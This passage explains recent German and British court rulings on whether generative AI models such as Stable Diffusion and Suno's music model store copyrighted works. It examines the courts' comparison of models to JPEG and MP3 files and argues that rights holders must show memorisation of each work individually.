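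Both courts' findings of fact can be correct, because the courts considered different evidence. The London court considered a claim about a model as a whole, and its finding is right for the average image, about which Stable Diffusion can hold only a few bits. The Munich court considered particular lyrics that the chatbot had reproduced. But a model may contain a given photograph even if it stores no pixel values, since a JPEG file doesn't store them directly either. Llama may likewise contain *Harry Potter* without storing its letters.

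The Munich court used that comparison in a second case on 31 July 2026, when it ruled for GEMA against Suno, an American company whose model generates music. n-tv's *KI-Musikfirma Suno darf bestimmte Songs nicht mehr nutzen* (2026) lists "Atemlos", "Mambo No. 5" and "Forever Young" among the songs at issue. The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the court based its ruling on six sample songs. The court found that Suno had infringed copyright by copying the songs for training, by memorising them in the model, by offering the model to the public and through the model's outputs. Rath's *Klage der Gema* (2026) reports that Suno must pay damages.

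The court compared the model to JPEG and MP3 files, which also store a work imperfectly and in a form that looks nothing like it. The comparison suits songs that the model can reproduce but is misleading for the training data as a whole. A music player's MP3 files preserve every song at a similar quality, whereas a generative model may keep one song nearly intact and almost nothing of another. Evidence that a model has stored six songs is not evidence that it has stored a seventh, so each owner has to show that the model can reproduce their own work.
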